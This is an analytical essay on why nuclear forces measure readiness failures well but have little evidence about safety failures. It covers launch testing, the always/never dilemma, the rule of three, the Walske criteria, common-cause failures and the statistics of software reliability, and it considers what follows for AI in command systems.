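# Why military organizations see readiness failures and overlook safety failures, and what follows for AI in nuclear forces

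## What a nuclear force must always do and never do

Military organizations quickly find out when their nuclear weapons might fail to launch on a valid order, but they can go decades without noticing that the weapons have become more likely to launch or explode without one. This is because crews can rehearse a launch and examiners can grade it, whereas unauthorized launches and accidental detonations are so rare that the safeguards against them can decay with almost no visible sign.

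Commanders now want artificial intelligence in the systems that surround nuclear weapons, so the claim matters for what engineers will build those systems to do. The public evidence is mostly American and has large gaps. For example, the Pentagon's instruction on controlling the use of nuclear weapons is classified.

### Positive and negative control

Positive control is the assurance that a nuclear force will use its weapons when it receives a valid order. Negative control is the assurance that no weapon will launch or detonate without one, whether by accident or through an unauthorized act. Official American documents often use "positive control" to mean secure custody of a weapon, which is closer to negative control. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, follows the scholars' usage, in which positive control means that the weapons "always can be used".

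In the United States, a valid order is one that comes from the president, whom the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) names as the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, reports the prevailing expert view that nobody can veto such an order. An order from the president is therefore valid whether or not the reasons for it are good.

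Both kinds of control depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack, support the president's decision and carry the order to the forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, including warning satellites, radars, command posts, telephone lines and radio terminals. The Pentagon lists five functions for the system: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them. Its description of directing the forces includes both kinds of control, "assuring positive control and preventing unauthorized use".

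The US military calls the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "nuclear surety." The Department of Defense acknowledges in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, that the term has no universally accepted definition. In practice, four standards define it, and all of them concern negative control. They require the services to prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, inadvertent arming or launch, unauthorized physical or digital access, and a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident.

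In these rules, "never" means a very small probability. The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. It also sets numerical limits for weapon design. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident.

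With two possible states of the order and two possible outcomes, there are four cases.

| | Weapon launched or detonated | Weapon not used |
|---|---|---|
| Valid order | Positive control has worked | Readiness failure |
| No valid order | Safety failure | Negative control has worked |

A nuclear force has a readiness failure when it fails to receive, authenticate or carry out a valid order in the required time. It has a safety failure when a weapon detonates by accident, or is launched or otherwise used without a valid order. The Pentagon defines "safety" more narrowly and puts theft and sabotage under "security".

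Exercises can provide results for the top row of the table. A practice message takes the place of the president's order, and examiners watch whether the crew responds correctly and in time. The bottom row gets the same result every ordinary day, because no order is given and no weapon is used. That result looks the same whether the safeguards are excellent or the force has been lucky.

### Accidental, unauthorized and mistaken use

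"Accidental nuclear war" can mean any of three different events, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

An accidental detonation or launch is one that nobody intended. It could start when an aircraft carrying a bomb crashes and burns, or when lightning sends current through a circuit. Engineers protect against such accidents by designing the weapon to fail harmlessly. The Department of Defense distinguishes safety, which concerns how things fail, from reliability, which concerns what must work.

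Unauthorized use occurs when someone who lacks the authority, perhaps an officer with access or a thief, deliberately sets out to fire a weapon. Safeguards against this include codes, guards, background checks and the rule that two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon.

Mistaken use begins with a false alarm, a warning of attack when there is no attack. *False Alarms, True Dangers* (Barrett, 2016) gives a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction as examples of events that one country might misread as an attack. Suppose a fault in a warning system shows missiles that do not exist. Officers judge the signal to be genuine, and the president accepts their judgement and orders retaliation. The command system sends crews an emergency action message, the coded order to launch. The crews decode the message and check it, and it passes because it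 did come from the president. They then enter their codes and launch the missiles.

No lock failed in this story, and nobody exceeded their authority. Every authorization check tested where the order came from, but none tested whether the attack was real. The launch therefore belongs in the upper left cell of the table, among the successes. Nor does it violate the Pentagon's surety standards, whose exceptions to the ban on deliberate launch include "when directed by competent authority". Mistaken use is a failure of warning and judgement, not strictly of negative control. Stronger positive control even makes it more dangerous, because reliable crews and links will also reliably carry out a mistaken order.

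Analysts such as Barrett call a war that starts from a false alarm "inadvertent", while the Pentagon uses the same word for arming or launching a weapon unintentionally. The difference also matters when weighing evidence. False alarms happen, and are recorded, far more often than unauthorized launches, but those records are evidence about sensors and the people who interpret them, and are of little use in judging whether the locks would prevent an unauthorized launch.

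### The always/never dilemma

Political scientist Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, gave the conflict between the two demands its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Weapons must always work when their use is properly ordered and must never work otherwise, and steps toward one goal tend to make the other harder to meet.

Feaver and Giles David Arceneaux explain the mechanism in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022). A government that fears a surprise attack on its capital can authorize lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The force can then retaliate even if the leaders are dead, but fewer people have to agree before a weapon is used. If a government keeps every decision at the top, its force responds more slowly, and an enemy who kills the leadership may prevent any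 response. Every state must give its crews the ability to fire at some point before it can use its weapons, so Arceneaux and Feaver focus on whether it does so in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. States whose arsenals or leaders are vulnerable to attack feel pressure to do it sooner.

Deterrence requires weapons that work when ordered and don't go off otherwise. A threat to use weapons that might not work is hard to believe. But if the weapons may go off whatever the other side does, the other side has little reason to comply with the threat. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* makes the latter point, along with the more familiar one that weapons kept constantly ready are more likely to be used inadvertently.

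Scott Sagan took up Feaver's phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book about accidents and near accidents in the American nuclear force during the Cold War. Sagan writes, in a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military commands "have been asked to do the impossible". Political leaders wanted a force that could strike an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any time, even after absorbing a nuclear attack, but that would never have a serious accident or an unauthorized use. Sagan concludes that the commands did worse than the public knew but better than anyone had a right to expect, and that the problems did not come from incompetence.

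### A lock that needs a code

The permissive action link illustrates the dilemma. It is a lock, in or attached to a nuclear weapon system, that prevents arming or launching until someone enters the right code. It stops a thief or an officer acting alone, who does not have the code. But it also stops a loyal crew with a valid order if the code fails to arrive, someone enters it wrongly under stress, or the mechanism jams. There has long been disagreement over which American weapons should have these locks.

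Let *r* be the chance that a crew carries out a valid order in time without the lock, and *u* the chance that an unauthorized attempt on the weapon succeeds without it. Suppose the lock opens in time for an authorized crew with probability *a*, and for an intruder with probability *b*. If these events are independent, adding the lock changes *r* to *ra* and *u* to *ub*. With invented values of *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01, the crew's chance of carrying out a valid order in time falls by 1 percent, and an intruder's chance of success falls by 99 percent.

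Most people would accept that trade-off. In 300 launch exercises, the lock will cause about three failures, and the organization will have a date and a report for each. If nobody tries to steal or misuse a weapon in those years, the operating record will not show the lock's benefit. Engineers can estimate *b* by attacking the lock in a laboratory, but they cannot learn from those tests how often people will attempt theft or misuse, or how they will do it.

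At least one official measure works as the example suggests. Hayes analyses a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear operations, on how the armed services should test their nuclear weapon systems. The instruction requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and complete every necessary step within the time limit. Those steps include operating the permissive action link, so time spent on the lock counts against the crew. Hayes finds no comparable insight into negative control in the document. This is unsurprising in a manual about whether weapons will work, and classified documents may cover negative control.

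Some measures serve both requirements at once. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires the makers of American warheads to secure their supply chain against components with malicious content. A doctored chip could override the controls that stop unauthorized use, or it could disable the weapon so that a valid order has no effect. Finding the chip before it goes into the warhead prevents both. The department calls the first harm "deliberate unauthorized use" and the second "denial of authorized use", though the second term covers only harm from unauthorized acts, not ordinary breakdowns.

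### The argument as a chain

The claim about what military organizations see, together with its consequence for equipment, comes down to four steps:

1. Readiness produces data, because crews can practise receiving and carrying out orders, and examiners can count the results.
2. Safety produces almost no data, because the failures that matter most hardly ever happen.
3. Careers and budgets follow the data, so officers and offices put their effort where results show.
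4. Designers and buyers therefore shape equipment, including AI systems, for readiness.

Each link can fail separately. Readiness data may be plentiful and still mislead. Hayes repeats a 1987 warning from Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, that a command system under nuclear attack would behave so differently from the peacetime system that a single figure for its reliability would mean little. If so, organizations also miss some readiness failures, and the difference between how well they see readiness failures and safety failures is smaller than it looks.

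There may be more data on safety than the argument suggests. The armed services inspect nuclear units, certify their people and equipment, and must report an unsatisfactory inspection to a senior Pentagon official within 24 hours. But evidence about the final outcome remains scarce, and whether inspection scores are a fair substitute depends on what the inspectors look at.

The claim that data affects careers and budgets is about how organizations behave. It is close to Sagan's account of how they lose sight of their goals, and it competes with other explanations. Budgets may instead depend on doctrine, rivalry between the services or the last scandal. The surety standards can support either side. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Pentagon official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that they had not changed in substance since 1960.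 That could mean that officials neglected the standards or that the standards were right the first time. When officials revised them in December 2024, they cited the threat to digital equipment, and no unauthorized launch had prompted the change.

Leaders may instead have weighed the dangers and chosen to favour readiness, which would also explain the whole pattern. Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist whose 1958 paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror" did much to shape American nuclear doctrine, recommended greater alertness, dispersal and mobility to protect the force from surprise attack. As Narang and Sagan recount, he acknowledged that these steps would raise the risk of an unintended war, but judged the increase to be significant but smaller than the added protection. Because people can knowingly accept such a risk, as he did, equipment that favours readiness is by itself weak evidence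 that leaders overlooked the danger. The argument needs cases in which safeguards got worse and the people in charge did not know.

The step from budgets to design can also fail, since a buyer may want a new technology to improve safety. Lin (2025) sees ways AI could improve nuclear surety, but says its use must put minimizing catastrophic risk first and preserve human judgement in critical decisions. Political leaders can also impose a limit from outside. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement would keep a machine from giving the order, but a president who believed a machine's false warning could still give a valid order.

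## How missed launches are measured

The argument starts with the claim that readiness produces data. Two public documents show how this happens for American land-based missiles. One is the 2020 testing instruction that Hayes analysed, U.S. Strategic Command's *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (2025), known as SI 526-01. The Nautilus Institute obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act and posted the released parts in 2025, though most of the text remains classified. The other is Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023), an unclassified manual for testing the Minuteman III, which the Air Force keeps in underground silos around three bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota.

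### From practice order to ignition signal

Twice a year, the Air Force runs a Simulated Electronic Launch, in which part of a missile squadron, usually two control centres and six silos, goes through a launch up to the signal that would ignite the first stage. *625th STOS ensures nuclear readiness with SELM test* (Waller, 2026) describes one that units from four states carried out on June 3, 2026, at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Planners schedule these tests up to five years ahead.

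Crews first test the missiles in the chosen silos without altering anything. All the missiles must be on alert, and Air Force Global Strike Command forbids maintenance done only to make the test succeed. Maintenance teams then disconnect the silos electrically from the rest of the squadron, replace the operational codes with test codes and put safing pins in the missiles. Inspectors check the work and seal each launch tube with a signed and dated paper label.

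Strategic Command arranges for an exercise version of the emergency action message. On the first test day, a crew aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft sends launch commands to half the missiles, because the aircraft is the backup if an attack destroys the control centres. On the second day, crews in the control centres send them to the other half.

| Step | What happens | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
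| Readiness check | Crews send test commands to each missile while it is still on alert | Every command and response, and a score for each silo within 24 hours |
| Order | Crews receive, decode and authenticate the exercise message | Whether they received a valid message and finished within the time limit |
| Launch command | A crew in the aircraft or a control centre commits the missiles to launch | The time, and whether the command came from the air or the ground |
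| Countdown | The silo and missile run through the final sequence | The time and a score for each silo, within 12 hours of the end of the test day |
| Inspection | Teams collect printouts from the test equipment and examine the silos where explosives fired | Any reading or part outside its permitted range |

At two of the silos, the test sets off some of the actual explosive devices that prepare a missile for flight. At least once every two years, the test also throws open a silo door. In Montana in September 2025, a door weighing more than 100 tons shot into a pile of sand, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center.

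Test flights cover what comes after ignition. Headquarters chooses a missile from a representative sample of the force at least 210 days before the launch. The missile's base tests it in the silo, takes it apart and ships it to Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. There, a team from the base helps reassemble it with tracking equipment and dummy warheads, and a crew launches it over the Pacific. Strategic Command wants these flights to begin with an exercise message too, if feasible. The Air Force flew one of these test flights, Glory Trip 257, on November 17, 2026, according to Minot Daily News' *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (2026).

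Smaller tests happen far more often. In a programme called Olympic Play, crews in every missile squadron send a monthly series of test commands to the missiles on alert. The nine squadrons together run 108 rounds a year. At least twice a month at each base, the airborne launch crew sends a radio test to every silo and tries to reach every control centre by voice.

### How a fault becomes a record

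Scoring depends mainly on whether a fault would have prevented a launch. A silo is scored "successful" if it completes the test without a fault, "successful with anomaly" if it has a fault that would not prevent a launch, and "failure" if it has one that would. "No test" is used when, for example, the silo was off alert or the test equipment was faulty.

As the one exception in the rules for simulated launches, a failed UHF radio unit counts as an anomaly, not a failure. A silo needs this unit to receive commands from the aircraft. The manual contains no explanation for the exception. A missile with a failed radio can still receive commands from the control centres on the ground, but not if those centres are destroyed.

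When a fault appears during a simulated launch, the Air Force normally forms a team to investigate it. If the test equipment did not cause the fault, the team impounds the silo, tests or removes the suspect parts, and keeps them away from working stock. The team then reports the probable cause, the part and serial numbers, the effect on the ability to launch, and its recommendations. The silo returns to alert only after the base's missile commander and the commander of the test group agree to release it. After a failed test flight, investigators may also have to work out whether the same fault could affect the rest of the force.

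Each base reports the results of its monthly tests within three working days, and engineers write up every anomaly. A silo is scored on its first response to a command, so a quick repair does not erase the failure. A scoring panel then reviews the results for specific equipment failures, repairs and worrying trends.

Strategic Command's instruction also provides for three reliability databases, one each for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and bombs. Hayes describes each as typically a table of all test results in chronological order, with comments explaining why a test failed or why analysts excluded it. The entries must be detailed enough for a reader to reproduce the reliability figures that planners use.

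Early in a weapon's life, tests estimate its reliability to a required precision. Later, annual tests check whether reliability has fallen by more than a set amount. Strategic Command has kept the amounts and confidence levels secret, but an invented case shows why the number of tests matters. Suppose a missile's reliability falls from 90 to 80 percent, and officials would act on three or more failures among the 12 silos tested in simulated launches each year. They would catch the fall about 44 percent of the time. If reliability had stayed at 90 percent, they would still wrongly act about 11 percent of the time.

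Simulated launches alone are therefore too few to reveal a moderate decline within a year. The monthly tests produce many more results but check fewer of the steps. A service that cannot run enough tests must request a waiver and estimate the smallest decline it could still detect, so officials have some idea of what the tests could miss.

### The chance that a warhead arrives

Planners use the test results to judge what a strike would achieve. Their basic measure of a weapon is weapon system reliability (WSR), the probability that a warhead will detonate at or over its aim point, leaving aside enemy action. For the Minuteman, Air Force Global Strike Command calculates WSR by multiplying the reliabilities of launch, powered flight, guidance, reentry vehicle and warhead. Small weaknesses therefore compound, and five parts that each work 98 percent of the time give a missile that works about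 90 percent of the time.

Damage expectancy is the probability of achieving the desired level of damage to a target. It equals the probability that the warhead arrives, multiplied by the probability that it then does the damage. This second probability depends on such things as the warhead's yield and accuracy, the height at which it explodes and the hardness of the target. The formula for the probability of arrival (PA) is:

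PA = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)

- PLS usually stands for pre-launch survivability, the chance that the weapon survives an enemy attack until it can be launched.
- WSR is the weapon system reliability just described.
- PTP is the probability to penetrate, meaning the chance of getting past enemy defences.
- PCLIP is the probability of clipping terrain. Hayes takes this to mean striking the ground on the way to the target, a danger mainly for low-flying cruise missiles.

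The formula has no term for the order to launch. Under the instruction, a separate figure, command and control procedures (CCP) reliability, gives the chance that crews will receive a valid message and act on it in time. It covers the period from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon. The services must report this figure "to identify deficiencies and/or trends", but Strategic Command leaves it out of WSR and therefore out of the probability of arrival.

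Hayes illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A missile has a WSR of 0.90, and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it. The chance that both go right is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. A planner who looked only at WSR would expect 90 detonations from 100 missiles, before any losses to the enemy, but the average would be 76.5. The average also doesn't show that failures could cluster. Mechanical faults are mostly scattered among the missiles, but one lost message could keep a whole squadron from launching.

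Hayes argues that the official figures may give commanders false confidence and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The claim about presidents is a guess, and SI 526-01 provides no evidence for it. In their classified work, planners may also allow for command failures. Even if they do not, the services must still measure crew performance, explain their methods and report changes. The responsible officials could therefore learn of a decline in performance without the arrival formula including it.

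The radio link between the launch aircraft and the silos is graded separately. Connectivity of 99 percent over 12 months is fully satisfactory and anything below 96 percent is unacceptable, with three grades in between, so a drop of just over three percentage points can take the link from the best grade to the worst. Hayes found no rule for converting these grades into CCP reliability. If connectivity at one base fell from 99 to 96.5 percent, planners could not determine from the released text how much less likely the crews there were to carry out an order.

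### Rehearsal and war

Davies (2026), in *91st Missile Wing successfully conducts SELM test*, quotes Colonel Jimmy Schlabach, commander of the missile wing at Minot, as saying the June test ensures every link in the launch chain performs as designed "under realistic conditions". The test uses real equipment and real crews, but the crews know it is coming and practise beforehand on a trainer. During the test, security forces hold no exercises at the silos involved, and less urgent maintenance is postponed.

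No missile goes through the whole chain where it is deployed. The simulated launch ends at the ignition signal, and the test flight uses a missile that technicians have moved to California and rebuilt. No test flight carries a live nuclear warhead. Analysts have to combine results from different missiles, tested in different places, to estimate how one missile would perform in war.

Ashton Carter went further in 1987, objecting to a single reliability figure for the command system. As Hayes summarizes it, engineers can estimate a missile's reliability by repeated testing, but a command system's ability to pass messages would change from moment to moment during an attack. Nuclear explosions would disturb the atmosphere and block radio signals. Aircraft would fly in and out of range, batteries would run down, and the enemy would destroy the ground stations that control satellites. Some links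 might later recover. Any estimate would rest on a great many assumptions.

Carter also expected people to behave differently in war. Procedures would change abruptly, and operators would try to improvise even though designers built the system to discourage it. Hayes concludes from this that a realistic rehearsal of such improvisation would undermine the authentication rules that prevent unauthorized launches. On this view, the safeguards limit how well a military can test its readiness.

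The Air Force does test some wartime conditions. Every year it checks how well missile facilities withstand electromagnetic pulses, including the pulse from a direct nuclear attack. Some simulated launches put silos on emergency power, and the aircraft is used on the assumption that the ground crews may be dead or cut off. These tests only partly answer Carter's objection, which concerns many failures happening at once while the people in charge change their procedures.

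A long peacetime record does not show whether communications with nuclear forces would survive a nuclear attack. In March 2019, General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, told senators that the system had not lost connectivity with the nuclear force in 27 months. He took this as a sign of the system's resilience but admitted he could not explain it.

Today's nuclear forces have never received a wartime launch order, so the evidence that they would carry one out comes from rehearsals, component tests and calculations. Readiness data are proxies for performance in a war that no military can rehearse, just as inspection results are proxies for safety. The difference is that a military can rehearse most of the steps in a launch many times and learn something from each failure.

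### Practising refusal

Examiners could also test refusal in drills by sending crews forged, altered or expired orders and counting how many they accept. CCP reliability excludes that count because it is defined only for valid messages. Similarly, doctors who try a medical test only on sick patients learn how often it detects the disease, but not how often it wrongly indicates disease in healthy people.

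Two crews could therefore earn the same CCP score even if one would accept a forgery. Authentication is one of the timed steps, so an examiner might mark down a crew that openly skipped it. But if every practice message is genuine, nobody learns whether the check would catch an invalid one. Trainers may well send crews invalid messages and record how they respond, but this measure would not include the results.

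The scoring of silos has the same bias, because the manual defines a failure as a fault that would prevent launch. One of the readiness checks before a simulated launch is an "inhibit test", whose name suggests that it concerns a command to stop a launch. If a silo failed this test in a way that left the missile able to launch when it should not, the fault would not fit the manual's definition. This is an inference from the wording, and there is no public record of such a case.

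Military organizations therefore know less about safety than about readiness partly by choice, since they could run more exercises in which the right response is to do nothing. Such exercises would still leave a gap. A launch follows a known procedure, but a thief or forger can choose a method that no examiner has thought of, so passing tests against some kinds of forged order is weak evidence about how an organization would handle a new kind.

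An instruction about reliability testing also cannot show that safety goes unmeasured elsewhere. Air Force Global Strike Command ranks safety above realism in its tests and gives safety officers a vote on whether a test proceeds. If a fault at a test silo affects nuclear safety, crews must remove the missile's warhead section and return it to base. Under the manual, safety reports go through separate channels, and neither the first report on a test flight nor the investigation of a failed simulated launch can replace them.

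## What a record without unauthorized launches can prove

As far as the public knows, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and nobody has launched one without authority. Because such events are so rare, years without one prove very little about whether the safeguards work, although many people take them as proof.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a chance *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials with no failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became surprising, and by convention they call a result surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The limit is the value of *p* that solves:

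(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The largest series was still compatible with 4 such outcomes in every 1,000 operations, and the smallest with 120 in every 1,000.

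Tests that produce some failures are much more informative. If two of 20 test flights fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 32 percent. That range is wide, but it excludes a failure rate of one in 1,000. Another 80 flights with the same proportion of failures would narrow the range to between 5 and 18 percent.

The American nuclear force has operated for about 80 years without an unauthorized launch. That record rules out only risks above about 3.7 percent a year, or one launch every 27 years on average. Supporting a claim of one in a million per year from the record alone would take about three million force-years (years of operation by one country's force) without a launch. All nine nuclear-armed states together have roughly 500. If their forces were equally risky, the limit would fall to 0.6 percent a year for each.

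A clean record is even worse at revealing change. Suppose the risk of an unauthorized launch rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year because crews have grown careless or a new computer has a hidden flaw. The chance of a decade without one falls only from 99 to 90 percent. An official who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the risk had risen would still put it at 48 percent after ten years without an unauthorized launch. At the higher risk, it would take 69 years for an unauthorized launch to become more likely than not.

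Readiness testers can detect a decline far more easily. In the earlier example of a missile whose reliability fell from 90 to 80 percent, they had a 44 percent chance of detecting the drop within a year.

### Years that are not alike

The rule of three also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. This assumption fails whenever nuclear forces change their weapons, procedures or computers.

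Crews kept the nuclear core of early American bombs, for example, separate until shortly before use, so a plane crash could not cause a nuclear explosion (Weaver, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Sandia National Laboratories, 2014). In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core inside the weapon. Bombers carrying the early weapons had crashed without a nuclear explosion, but those crashes are no evidence about the safety of sealed weapons. Engineers later developed a much safer design, but as late as 1990 only half of the American stockpile had it.

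Counting accidents instead of years doesn't help much. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* reports 36 accidents involving American nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Treated as 36 independent trials, they rule out only detonation risks above 8 percent per accident. Several of the early accidents involved bombs without a core in place, so the number of real trials is smaller. Some crashes exposed four weapons at once, but weapons in the same crash are not independent trials.

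The risk also varies from week to week. Bennett notes that in a crisis, forces go on higher alert, some safeguards are removed and leaders have less time to decide. If most of the risk falls in a few such weeks, the 80-year record may contain only a handful of informative trials. The American and Soviet record is also a poor guide to newer nuclear states, which have small, dispersed arsenals and limited warning systems.

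Strictly applied, the rule restarts the count of clean years at zero when a force installs a new control system. Five clean years with the new system would rule out only risks above 45 percent a year. Engineers know more than that because they can study the parts and compare the new system with the old one. But they are then relying on a judgement that the two systems are similar, which the clean record cannot confirm. Near misses can add some information if people notice them and interpret them correctly.

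### One in a billion

The Pentagon limits the probability of premature detonation to one in a billion per weapon lifetime and one in a million per accident. These limits, which engineers still call the Walske criteria, come from a March 14, 1968, letter from Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission.

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) describes how Walske and the engineers arrived at these limits. A typical requirement at the time was one in a million, but it did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Walske observed that if it meant per weapon, with about 10,000 weapons in the country, the national risk would be about 1 in 100. No one in authority could accept that politically. Sandia's engineers had been aiming for one in a million per accident, so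 that became the limit for accidents. For everyday conditions, Walske and the engineers settled on one in a billion, which cut the national risk to 1 in 100,000.

The everyday limit therefore came from a judgement about what risk was tolerable, and nobody had measured whether the weapons met it. In his letter, Walske even expressed the understanding that the new standards would not add to the cost or time of developing weapons.

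The limits also cover only some of the ways a weapon could detonate. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes the letter, which concerns premature detonation "due to bomb (warhead) component malfunctions". Its limit applies before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which must come before final arming and firing, and assumes that the weapon receives no other signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. The Department of Defense's current version no longer mentions component malfunctions, but its limits still apply only before the weapon receives its enabling signals. The calculation excludes an explosion caused by a rogue officer who managed to send the right signals, so the one-in-a-billion limit for hardware cannot be used to estimate the risk of an unauthorized launch.

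Engineers also cannot prove such a number by testing whole weapons. By the rule of three, showing that a part fails no more than once in a million times would take about three million tests without a failure. Wolfgang gives a rougher figure of tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, already more than the laboratories would ever make.

Engineers get around this by putting several barriers in series, all of which must fail before the weapon can detonate. Showing that one barrier fails no more than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If two such barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A third such barrier lowers it to one in a billion. Brewer's *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* calls this kind of decomposition the only way to assert confidently that a weapon meets the limits.

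If the barriers are independent, the method tends to overestimate the risk. The figure from testing each barrier is already a pessimistic upper limit, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits compounds the pessimism.

### When one cause defeats several barriers

Everything depends on that independence. Suppose each of two barriers fails by itself once in 1,000 accidents, and there is also a chance *c* that a single cause will disable both. The total risk per accident is then roughly:

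c + 1/1,000,000

If *c* is 1 in 10,000, the weapon is about 100 times as dangerous as the limit allows. To meet the limit, engineers would have to show that *c* is below one in a million. They cannot show this by testing the barriers separately, so they would still have to prove the kind of tiny probability that they had divided the problem to avoid proving.

In January 1961, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. As Weaver recounts, one of them had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three. A single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. An analyst who gave each mechanism a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and multiplied the four figures would have put the chance of all four failing at one in a trillion. That calculation assumes the mechanisms fail independently, but they were all in the same falling bomb, and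 some were designed to respond to the conditions of a real drop.

Fire poses the same problem for modern weapons. Wolfgang describes a warhead with two "stronglinks", switches that stay locked unless they receive a particular signal. If a downed power line touches the warhead, the two switches together provide the required one-in-a-million protection. But if fuel is also burning around it, the heat will eventually make both switches fail. Designers therefore add a "weaklink", a part the weapon needs to detonate and that heat destroys well before the switches fail. This works because engineers can measure when materials melt, and it depends much less on guessing how often fires will happen.

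It is harder to protect against causes that nobody has thought of. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident on an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Brewer recommends barriers that differ in function, timing and physical properties, but warns that people are bad at imagining how things can fail and are tempted to rely too much on independence.

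Multiplying probabilities can also make a guess look like a measurement. Stevens recalls a dispute in 1967 and 1968 over what would happen if a warhead's conventional explosive went off at one particular point. The chance of a nuclear yield in that case was about 1 in 1,000, far above the one in a million that people understood the rules to allow. But someone could argue that an explosion was unlikely to start at that exact point. If that chance was also, say, 1 in 1,000, the product was one in a million and the design seemed acceptable. Stevens saw this as a basic weakness of the method, which tends not to carry the uncertainty in each figure through to the result. In April 1968, the Pentagon ruled out this argument by requiring that the chance of a nuclear yield be no more than one in a million for an explosion starting at any single point.

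Engineers can use physical experiments to find shared causes of failure without waiting for an accident. In the late 1960s, a new safety group at Sandia studied how weapon parts behaved in fires and other abnormal conditions. According to Weaver, the group found that circuit boards could melt and form new connections, and that wires on opposite sides of a warhead could touch. These results overturned basic assumptions about designs that had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion.

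### Testing software

Software makes both problems worse. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined whether testing could show that life-critical software was reliable enough for uses such as flying an airliner. A typical target was one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software met this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the testing would take more than three centuries.

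Adding barriers also helps less here. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote, but different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could show the versions' failures were independent enough without the same impossible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a belief about the risk and revises it as evidence comes in. If the analyst knows almost nothing about a program at first, and it then runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as a complete analysis of a simple design. A test also has to resemble real use, because millions of routine messages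 may never include the combination of damage, delay and conflicting data that would make a command system fail.

### How much depends on prior belief

The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. Eighty years without an unauthorized launch are compatible with an annual risk of one in a million or of 1 percent. Bayesian methods can produce a best estimate, but when there are no failures, that estimate depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

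The three analysts in this invented example have seen the same 80 force-years without an unauthorized launch. Each started with a belief about how often such launches happen, equivalent to having seen one in a certain number of earlier force-years.

| Starting belief | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after 80 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| One launch in 10 force-years | 10% | 1.1% |
| One launch in 100 force-years | 1% | 0.56% |
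| One launch in 10,000 force-years | 0.01% | 0.0099% |

The most pessimistic analyst has to change their mind in light of the record, while the most optimistic one's view barely changes. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 50.

The estimate depends on the starting assumptions even when an analyst claims to have no opinion. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that several standard ways of representing ignorance lead to very different answers when no failures have occurred. For 80 force-years without a failure, two common choices give average risks of 1.2 and 0.6 percent a year. Both begin by assigning a 50 percent chance to a yearly risk above one half, which nobody believes about a nuclear force. Winkler and colleagues recommend that analysts use what they know and report the full range of uncertainty.

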